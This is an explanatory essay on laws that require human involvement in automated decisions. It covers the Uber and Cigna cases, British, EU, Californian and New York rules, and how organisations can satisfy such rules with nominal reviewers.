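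Uber disputes the facts and denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* places the incidents between 2018 and 2022 and notes that Uber has appealed.

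The fine does give companies that have no reviewers at all a financial reason to add them. Uber called it disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Two hours of review for each driver, by an employee who costs €50 an hour, would have cost €12,600 that year. Reviewing temporary suspensions would have cost more, and Uber has said that they were usually brief, so a review would also have had to be fast. But where decisions are rare and serious, substantive review is so cheap that a company has little to gain from nominal review. It has more to gain in hiring, where one employer may have to reject thousands of people.

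### Britain writes the test into law

On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in British law under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. A company may now automate significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

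Parliament also defined the boundary in Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO had applied much the same test for years. Its earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, already excluded a "token gesture". The ICO now asks above all whether a person can really influence the outcome before it takes effect. That person needs the competence to judge the case and the authority and discretion to decide it differently.

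Under the ICO's draft guidance, designing or configuring the software does not count as human involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. Typing in the data does not count either. Organisations must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling, since reviewers may find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. This suggests that a review long enough for a simple record could be too short for a personality score.

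The draft also allows quick reviews. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, though the manager may need only a few minutes because the record is short and easy to understand.

The guidance does not seem to be final yet. The ICO opened its consultation on 31 March 2026, and in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Employers therefore have a binding definition but only a draft of the regulator's detailed criteria.

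### What employers told the regulator

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is the closest look so far at how companies apply this boundary. It draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers, none of them named, between March 2025 and January 2026. It was not an audit or an investigation. The ICO studied the employers' processes but not what happened to candidates, so the findings can't show how many people missed out on a job because of a nominal review. Employers that volunteer may also be more careful than average, in which case the problem is larger among other employers.

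Most of the employers used the software early in hiring, before a candidate met anyone. The ICO's *Key findings* lists tools that score CVs and written answers, assess candidates through games or psychometric tests, and analyse speech in video interviews to predict personality. Employers used them mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate schemes. In the ICO's example, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles.

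On paper, the employers had a reasonable argument that the software only supported a human decision. They generally required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand for the next stage. The ICO agrees that software can be used only to support a human decision. In its positive example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, has access to other material such as CVs, and then decides whom to reject.

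The ICO heard a different account of actual practice. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The regulator found managers who were unlikely to look at low scorers, and signs that in some cases nobody intervened in those rejections at all. It concluded that many employers were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, a cautious wording that fits evidence from interviews and documents. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that the practice isn't confined to the employers in the inquiry.

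This can happen even when managers are honest. At five minutes each, reading 10,000 applications would take a manager 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Reading only the 500 highest scorers would take 42 hours and would probably be enough to fill 100 roles. A manager who wants to find good people and trusts the score has little reason to read the other 9,500. Experimenters have tested a separate question, how accurately recruiters judge the applications they do read.

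### One manager, two kinds of decision

In the ICO's example, a manager only glances at candidates marked red, so they are entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions. Candidates marked green are not entitled to them if the manager weighs up their answers. The manager reviews only some of the candidates marked amber, so two people in that group can have different legal rights.

Meaningful involvement therefore has to be judged for each decision. An employer cannot establish it for a whole hiring process by pointing to a policy, a training course or an average. Suppose the manager spends 20 minutes on each of 100 green candidates and two seconds on each of 900 red ones. Nine in ten candidates then get only two seconds, although the average of about two minutes per candidate may sound respectable for a first screening.

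Many employers did not think they were automating decisions, so they had not set up the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. This left the candidates who got the least human attention without the safeguards they needed. Most of the privacy information that the ICO reviewed was too vague to tell candidates how the software used their data, and some employers only referred them to a third party's policy. A rejected candidate would have had little reason to suspect that no human had considered the application. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO regards as a good basis to build on.

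A very quick review can still be meaningful. If a candidate marked red left every answer blank, the manager can take in the whole application in five seconds and reject it properly. The manager in the ICO's case fails to review properly because he or she rejects people for their colour marking without considering their answers. No fixed minimum time would separate the two situations, although nobody can seriously read several pages of answers in two seconds.

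Judging each decision separately is fair to candidates but difficult for employers, who have to know which rejections received real attention. Few managers will record that they only glanced at a case. A cautious employer could treat the decision on every low-scoring candidate as automated and offer all of them the safeguards. The ICO similarly recommends that an organisation apply the safeguards to all its decisions if it can't confidently tell which ones will affect people significantly.

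Employers can also stay outside the rules without using a reviewer. Many began with yes-or-no questions, known as "kill questions", such as whether the applicant had the right to work in Britain, and the software rejected anyone who gave the wrong answer. The ICO does not consider this a decision by the system, because the software applies a fixed rule that a human set and does not evaluate the candidate. That reasoning is sensible for a legal requirement but less convincing for skills, which the ICO also mentions, because an employer could turn a judgement about quality into a series of strict yes-or-no requirements. Candidates rejected this way would have none of the safeguards, even if they had misread a question.

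### California lists what the human must do

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in July 2025. According to Rijo, the duties begin on 1 January 2027. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, will have to notify people beforehand, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to decide without human involvement.

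The regulations define that involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The manager who glances at a red score fails this test, because the candidate's answers are relevant and the manager has not analysed them. A temporary worker who reads every file but does not know what a score of 62 means also fails.

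This definition is more concrete than "meaningful", and a business can build a training course and a review form around it. The risk is that reviewers complete the form without analysing the decision. A business can easily document a reviewer's knowledge and authority in advance, but the reviewer has to analyse each case, and the definition sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for instance by producing a score that serves as a key factor. Under that draft, a business could not have escaped the rules merely by hiring a reviewer who relied on the score. The regulator dropped the phrase before adopting the rules, which moved California away from an approach that resembles the SCHUFA judgment.

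### New York City lets employers classify themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the tool's output substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

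An employer can therefore conclude for itself that the law does not apply to it because its managers give the score no more weight than the CV, and it does not have to publish this assessment. Unlike the Californian regulator, the city does not list anything the human must know or do. A manager might follow the score almost every time, but outsiders do not see the weights or the decisions.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the other 373 may have broken the law, but others may not use such tools or may have correctly concluded that the law did not cover theirs. Neither the researchers nor a job applicant could tell these groups apart from the outside.

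Enforcement has done little to clear this up. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. Waiting for complaints works badly under a law like this, because candidates who receive no notice may never learn that a tool scored them.

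### Choosing automation openly

One strong reply, at least in Britain, is that companies don't need a pretend reviewer because they can automate openly and provide the safeguards. Suppose the company with 10,000 applications lets software reject 9,900 people and offers each of them a human review. If 3% accept and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 99 hours, compared with 833 hours for a person to spend five minutes on every application. The company would save staff time unless more than about a quarter of the rejected candidates asked for a review.

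Admitting to automation may not damage an employer's reputation much either. In the ICO's research on public attitudes, people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs but warier of behavioural assessments based on profiling. An employer that uses personality games therefore has more reason to hide its automation by naming a manager as the decision-maker than one that screens for qualifications.

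The reply is weaker in the EU, where a company needs one of the three exceptions before it may automate the decision. European regulators accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist, so the contract exception is sometimes available. An employer with 300 applications would struggle to argue that automation is necessary. Consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. This employer has to review the applications properly or stop letting software reject people. Using a nominal reviewer instead would be cheaper but unlawful. Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can oversee high-risk hiring tools, would not by itself make the rejections human decisions.

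Safeguards can also be met in name only. They include human intervention, so a company could automate openly and then pay someone to confirm every rejection that a candidate contests. Proper review is easier at this stage, because there are fewer cases and the candidate has usually said what went wrong. A candidate who pointed out that a qualification was missed can also tell when the reply ignores it. But this protects only people who know they can object, and the vague privacy notices in the ICO's inquiry suggest that many would not know.

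Many employers in the inquiry also did not know they were automating decisions, so they could not choose to do so openly. The ICO now expects employers across the economy to review their own use of these tools. They could usefully start by checking whether anyone opened the rejected candidates' files.

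## Laws that order human oversight or a human final decision

Some laws require an organisation to have people oversee an AI system or to leave the final decision to a person. The organisation can't avoid this by labelling AI output or automating openly, so it matters how little that person could do without breaking the law.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that scores job applicants or borrowers. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable an overseer to do five things:

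- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button

These are all abilities, and the Act does not require the overseer to approve each output or read a minimum number of files.

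Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Otherwise the deployer can organise its staff as it likes, and the Act sets no maximum caseload.

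An employer that wanted to do the minimum could send one HR officer on a half-day course, write the power to reject any score into the officer's job description, and have the officer look at a dashboard for an hour every Friday afternoon. On paper, the officer has training and authority. The employer is weakest on "support", because an hour a week leaves no time to find mistakes in 2,000 applications. A regulator could reasonably argue that support includes time, but the Act doesn't define the term. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) concludes that the Act only partly puts its aims for oversight into practice, in part because it lacks provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

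Article 14 does require a human check of individual outputs for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person misses one false match in five, one in 25 will get past both when they work independently, and one in five when the second just copies the first. The real figure would probably lie in between, because a blurred photograph that misleads one person is likely to mislead the other. The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

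### Why nobody has enforced these duties yet

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up the responsible authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but there is no enforcement record to show how strictly authorities will read it.

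A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterward without additional obligations, until it significantly changes the design. In 2029, an employer could therefore be using a hiring tool that nobody designed for human oversight.

The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty that applies to AI systems of every risk level. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support it but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be trained, so an employer could not use the weaker rule to justify an untrained overseer.

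### A necessary click and a working brake

A person at the end of a process can act as a gate or a switch, and the difference helps to show whether they are overseeing it. Baum and Laux call the gate's role constitutive, because no decision takes effect without that person, and the switch's role corrective. They note that an older scale of automation places a computer that acts only if a human approves next to one that acts unless a human vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux consider the move from the first to the second a change in the kind of role the person has, while the scale treats it as just one more step towards automation.

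A bank's staff can easily have the first role without the second. Suppose the bank's software refuses loans, but no refusal goes out until one of ten clerks clicks "confirm". That makes the clerks' role constitutive. But their screen shows only a name and a score, and nobody has explained to them how the software calculates the score. Their only other button returns the case to the queue, where the next clerk will see the same score, so the clerks can delay a refusal but cannot correct it.

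After an update, the software starts reading blank income fields as zero, and the refusal rate jumps from 30% to 45%. None of the clerks sees the overall rate, so they keep confirming its decisions. Baum and Laux would count the clerks as humans in the loop, even if their clicks are routine, but not as overseers.

The bank could instead send the refusals automatically and appoint a risk officer who sees the refusal rate every hour, can open any file and can suspend the software. This officer would probably notice the jump and stop the system that morning. Baum and Laux's definition requires an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. The officer meets this definition without approving individual refusals.

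But the refusals would now count as solely automated decisions under data protection law, because no person takes part in each one. A bank that wanted to satisfy both laws without using an exception would need clerks who really decide and someone who watches the system as a whole. It could give both jobs to the same people, but Baum and Laux warn that this creates a conflict of interest, because someone who has to get through a queue of cases is in a poor position to question the system. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions.

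Experience can also make an overseer less independent. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. The doctor can still override an alert, but may overlook the same patients the system misses. The Act requires competence and training, but neither guarantees an independent view.

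Their distinction also depends on how one describes the process. The clerks are needed to send refusals but have no part in calculating scores, so the bank could choose whichever description suits it. An inspector could avoid this problem by asking what would have happened to a particular applicant if the clerk had disagreed with the score.

### Who has to counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The provider has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of its likely causes, such as heavy workloads and poor training. A provider can design a clearer screen and write a warning, but it can't stop an employer from giving one manager 10,000 applications to review.

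Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet the duty just by printing a sentence about over-reliance in the manual, because the Act requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nothing doesn't make it effective. They also think it plausible that deployers must counter the causes of automation bias they control, as part of supplying competent and trained people. This second argument is less secure, because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias and a deployer could argue that the legislators left it out on purpose.

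When a law names only one bias, a provider anxious to comply might design its system to cast doubt on its own output, and overseers might then reject good recommendations. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred occasional human mistakes to letting machines take over decisions.

### Whether anyone could prove it

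Laux and Ruschemeier point out that if a manager rejects a good candidate whom the software scored low, that one decision rarely shows whether the manager deferred to the score. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, and recreating a company's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the work, including the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps can expose the most obvious cases, but they are much weaker evidence against a manager who spent five minutes on an application and still followed the score. A deployer that keeps its logs for only the minimum six months may also have none left when a candidate complains in the eighth month.

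Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that treats hiring software as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, yet the overseer approves it. The overseer may have shown automation bias, or may have judged that 20 candidates were too few to show unfairness, since one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law also sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

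Some failures can still be proved. If the software misreads a salary or a date of birth, there is a right answer, and an investigator can check how often the overseer noticed such errors. Failure is hardest to prove where the overseer has to exercise judgement, and the need for judgement is often why lawmakers required a person.

A provider may also be able to avoid Article 14 by citing human review. Under Article 6(3), a system in a sensitive field can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether the system qualifies before selling it, and no authority has to check that decision in advance.

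Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a system that is only meant to support them. Such a system can then escape the rule meant to address over-reliance. They propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exception. The gap is smaller for most hiring and credit tools, because the Act always treats a system in these fields as high-risk if it profiles people.

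### What the human is supposed to add

In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman abilities, since overseers must monitor and interpret systems that they may not fully understand, and intervene in them. Oversight could then become an "empty shell". They also criticise EU technology law for assuming that a human makes a process safer or more legitimate without establishing how.

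If the human is there to reduce errors, legislators could compare error rates with and without one, and well-designed automation would sometimes do better. Corrêa and colleagues find two other purposes in the literature: giving people someone to hold accountable, and bringing empathy to decisions, as when a teacher learns why a student has been failing exams. A hired signer who never opens a file can be held accountable, at least formally, but corrects no errors and shows no empathy. If a law doesn't say which purpose it serves, an organisation can more easily choose the one that costs least to meet.

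The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets a platform remove a post automatically. But if the user complains, Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This focuses human attention on cases where someone has already explained what went wrong.

The drawback is that review comes after the harm and only for people who complain. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 5% of the removals are mistakes. If one in ten of the users affected complains and the staff correct all of those mistakes, the platform restores 5,000 posts and leaves 45,000 wrongly removed. Even a restored post may come back too late, for instance if it advertised a concert that has already taken place.

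A platform could also reduce human review of complaints to a formality by having a trained employee look at the software's proposed reply to each complaint and click "send" after five seconds. It might even argue that its staff can supervise a queue without reading every complaint. That argument is hard to reconcile with the ban on deciding solely by automated means, but the Act does not specify how much of the decision the employee has to make.

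### Four kinds of American rule

American legislators have written many versions of the human-involvement rule since 2025. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts them into four groups by what they require of the human or reserve for them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several more AI laws in September, the month after the essay appeared. The table places these and a Rhode Island law on therapy in the groups they fit best.

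| Kind of rule | Enacted | Still a bill in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Virginia HB 1642 (2025), Kentucky SB 4 (2025) | Various, including bills that only require companies to report whether a human reviews |
| Worker in command | California's law on clinical decisions (2026) | Federal Right to Override Act, California SB 1011 |
| Independent evidence | California SB 947 (2026) | Washington SB 5956 |
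| Reserved tasks | Texas SB 815 (2025), Rhode Island S 2197 (2026), California's laws on university faculty and public school staff (2026) | Illinois SB 3702 |

**Simple human review** is the easiest rule to meet in name only. Virginia does not let AI make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement". An official who reads a prisoner's risk score and signs the recommendation has arguably been involved. A judge would normally have to do more, because lawyers can challenge the score and a higher court may review the decision. But those safeguards come from court procedure. In Kentucky, whether a public body needs human review depends on the system's risk or use, so the body could avoid the review by classifying the system as low-risk.

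Some weaker bills only require a company to report whether a human takes part and how much. One advantage is that a company can comply by admitting that nobody reviews the output, so it has no legal need to hire someone to pretend to review it, although it might still do so to impress customers.

### Workers with the power to say no

Worker-in-command rules give workers control over the machines they use. California's SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An operator in a power company's control room could accept every recommendation without reviewing it and still comply, because the bill does not require workers to check the model's output. The bill would help an operator who already disagrees with a recommendation but fears the manager's reaction.

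Khan reports that an earlier version of the bill would have barred companies from using system designs or performance metrics that could pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. Without that ban, a company could grant the authority and then count every override against the operator in an annual review. A court might decide that such authority was no longer "unimpeded", but an operator who wanted to keep the job would have little reason to test this in court.

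The federal Right to Override Act would let health workers override a clinical support system if they judged this best for the patient. California has already enacted a related law, which requires licensed health workers to remain the decision-makers in clinical settings (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). That law makes clear who decides, but a nurse too busy to examine the patient's record may still just follow the software.

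### California's demand for evidence

SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, requires more than a signature. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, partly because he thought its rules were overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed the new version on 30 September 2026. According to the employment law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), the bill covers public and private employers of any size, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

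The law bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A California Legislature analysis of the June version of the bill lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, samples of the worker's output, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible evidence. Under that version, the employer could not use the system's output if nobody could corroborate it, or if the reviewer found it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

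Suppose a warehouse's software flags a worker as too slow and recommends dismissal. If the law requires a manager to corroborate the recommendation, a manager who just clicks "agree" breaks it. The easiest way to comply is to search the personnel file for something that fits, such as an old warning for lateness. Such a warning is poor evidence of slow work, but a manager who looks for support will often find some. The corroboration requirement does not clearly oblige the manager to look for evidence in the worker's favor, such as a record that the worker's scanner was broken that week.

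Even this manager leaves evidence that a lawyer can examine. Under Virginia's rule, a careful review and an empty one can produce the same signature. Under SB 947, a manager who did nothing has no supporting document to show, and one who picked an irrelevant document has to defend it. As it stood in June, the bill also entitled workers to request a year of their own data that the system had used, which would help them notice the broken scanner.

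Proper review need not be expensive here. An employer that disciplines or dismisses 200 people a year could spend an hour reviewing each case for $12,000 a year, assuming managers' time costs $60 an hour. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties. For an employer of that size, recordkeeping and lawsuits could well cost more than the managers' time.

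An employer may be able to avoid verifying the software's output by claiming that it did not rely "primarily" on the software. It could describe the flag as one factor among several, much as employers in New York City decide for themselves how much weight their hiring tools have. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a broader duty, under which employers would also have to verify the output when a system only assists in dismissals and discipline. If courts adopted that reading, an employer that described the software as an aid would still have to verify its output.

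SB 947 has also become narrower. The version Khan describes covered hiring and promotion, whereas the signed law concerns discipline and dismissal. Employers make far more hiring decisions, so they would save the most there by skipping the search for evidence. Washington's SB 5956 would similarly bar schools from disciplining students on the basis of an algorithm's prediction without an independent human investigation.

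### Tasks that only a person may do

Some laws try to avoid nominal review by keeping AI out of certain tasks, which in theory leaves no AI decision for a hired reviewer to approve. Illinois's SB 3702 lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans and decisions to admit or discharge a patient. Texas's SB 815 bars algorithms from denying healthcare benefits.

A nurse could let software draft an assessment, read the first line and sign it. If drafting counts as performing the task, the hospital has broken the rule. Otherwise, the rule requires only human review. The same difficulty arises under Rhode Island's law, which lets AI support mental healthcare but not replace therapeutic functions. A therapist who reads a chatbot's replies aloud to a patient is present throughout the session, but the chatbot is doing much of the therapy.

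California's new education laws focus on who holds the job. Merchant reports that administrators may not replace California State University faculty with AI, and that public school employees and contractors must be human. A lecturer who presents AI-written lectures and passes on AI-generated grades might still satisfy such a rule. The lecturer would keep the job, but students may get little of the lecturer's own judgement.

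Reserving a task for humans also has a drawback if AI would do it better. A hospital with no experienced triage nurse on duty overnight might serve patients better with accurate software and a doctor on call than with an exhausted nurse working alone. A legislature that reserves triage for nurses has to be confident that human judgement is worth the worse care in such cases, or require hospitals to have enough nurses.

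Khan expects the strongest protections to come from detailed rules for individual sectors and points to union contracts as templates. A contract can set a maximum caseload or ban override targets in a particular workplace, which is hard to do in a statewide law. Union members also work alongside the reviewers, so they may notice long before any regulator that the reviewers don't have time to read the files.

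## Doctors, lawyers and other professionals paid to sign

An employer can train an HR officer for half a day and call them a reviewer, but an outside body decides who may practise as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, and can withdraw that permission. Laws that reserve a decision for a licensed person rely on this outside control. A licensed signer owes professional duties that the employer cannot waive, may be liable for negligence, and can lose the right to do the same work for anyone else.

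The threat of professional discipline only works if the licensing body treats signing as professional work. A doctor who turns down claims for an insurer never meets the patients, and could argue that this is insurance administration, not medicine. An Arizona appeals court rejected that argument in 1997 in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners*, and let the state's medical board examine the conduct of an insurer's medical director who had refused to authorise gall bladder surgery. Not every state has taken Arizona's view.

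### Cigna's matching rule

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, employs doctors as medical directors to decide whether treatments are medically necessary. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors had rejected huge numbers of claims without opening the patients' files.

Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which lists the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with a diagnosis that isn't listed for it, the system flags the claim for denial. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches. PxDx is a matching rule, not a language model, and Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the article. But a doctor who signs whatever the software flags contributes just as little when the software is a modern AI system.

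According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken 40 hours at the average pace. At five minutes per claim, reviewing all 300,000 would have taken about 78 doctors working full time for those two months.

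The savings depended on the speed of the denials. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens before a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. For a cheap test, paying the claim could cost Cigna less than denying it that way. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each denial had gone through ordinary review at $200, Cigna would have spent about $3.6 million to save $2.4 million.

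One of the denied claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. One case cannot show how often PxDx denials were wrong, but this one shows that a doctor who consults the records can also make a poor decision. More review time alone would therefore not have prevented every bad denial.

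Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials standing without a second review. The plaintiffs who later sued put the figure at roughly 0.2% in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), but they took it from data on a different group of health plans, so Cigna's own estimate is the better guide.

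### Cigna's account

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already received their care before the review. A former executive who helped conceive the programme said Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

Cigna gave more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. The company said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved the denial only if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. Cigna also says the evidence will show that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate.

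Nobody can read all of that in 1.2 seconds. But if a batch contained 50 claims for the same test with the same diagnosis, a doctor could spend a minute checking the policy and apply it to all of them, averaging 1.2 seconds per claim. Each denial would follow Cigna's policy correctly. This is probably the best argument for the system, but it holds only if the policy leaves nothing to decide about the individual patient. Medical necessity often depends on the patient's history, which the doctor would not have seen.

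In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted that it had used the PxDx process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The admission does not settle whether the software or the doctors decided this, because Cigna regards the doctors' sign-off as part of the process.

### What the judge decided, and what remains an allegation

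In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the patients' lawsuit against Cigna proceed. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd held that reading the plans to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with their plain language, even under the most generous standard of interpretation available to Cigna.

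The plaintiffs also relied on California's rule that only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd found that they had adequately alleged a violation. He reasoned that doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds per claim could not even have been overseeing the algorithm.

Both rulings take the plaintiffs' account as true, as judges must at this stage. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) also notes this in reporting the decision. Drozd interpreted the plans, and his reading does not depend on how long the doctors spent on each claim. But no court has found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim or failed to review it.

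Drozd did resolve one factual dispute in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so Drozd dismissed those three from the claims about PxDx. A fourth plaintiff had received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what the system was only from the ProPublica article.

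He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to coverage. A doctor's failure to review a claim therefore does not prove that the patient was owed the money. The plaintiffs could still seek an order to change how Cigna handles claims.

One of the three plaintiffs with surviving claims left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. Of the two who remain, only Samantha Dababneh can still sue under California law. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027, more than four and a half years after the article. A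 similar case is under way in Connecticut.

The lawsuit names two Cigna companies as defendants and none of the doctors. If the plaintiffs win, Cigna will have to change its process, but the doctors whose licences made the denials possible may face no consequences.

### Telling the doctor what to read

That rule is older than SB 1120, which California passed in 2024, after the Cigna reports. Cigna could argue that it already complied, because a licensed professional signed every denial. SB 1120 makes that argument much harder, because the professional must now reach the decision by considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

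A doctor who sees only a procedure and a diagnosis code cannot meet that standard, no matter how long the review takes. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer would gain nothing by denying that its matching rule is an algorithm. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so an insurer could still show the doctor the patient's history and allow only ten seconds to read it.

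Washington followed with SB 5395, on prior authorisation, which is the approval that an insurer gives before treatment.

Accounts of Texas's SB 815 (2025) differ on whether it bans all AI denials or only those that AI makes alone. The text supports the broader reading. It prohibits companies that review claims from using an automated decision system to make all or part of an adverse determination, such as a finding that care is unnecessary. Having a doctor sign the software's denial would not make it comply, because the software would still have made part of the decision. Companies may still use such systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

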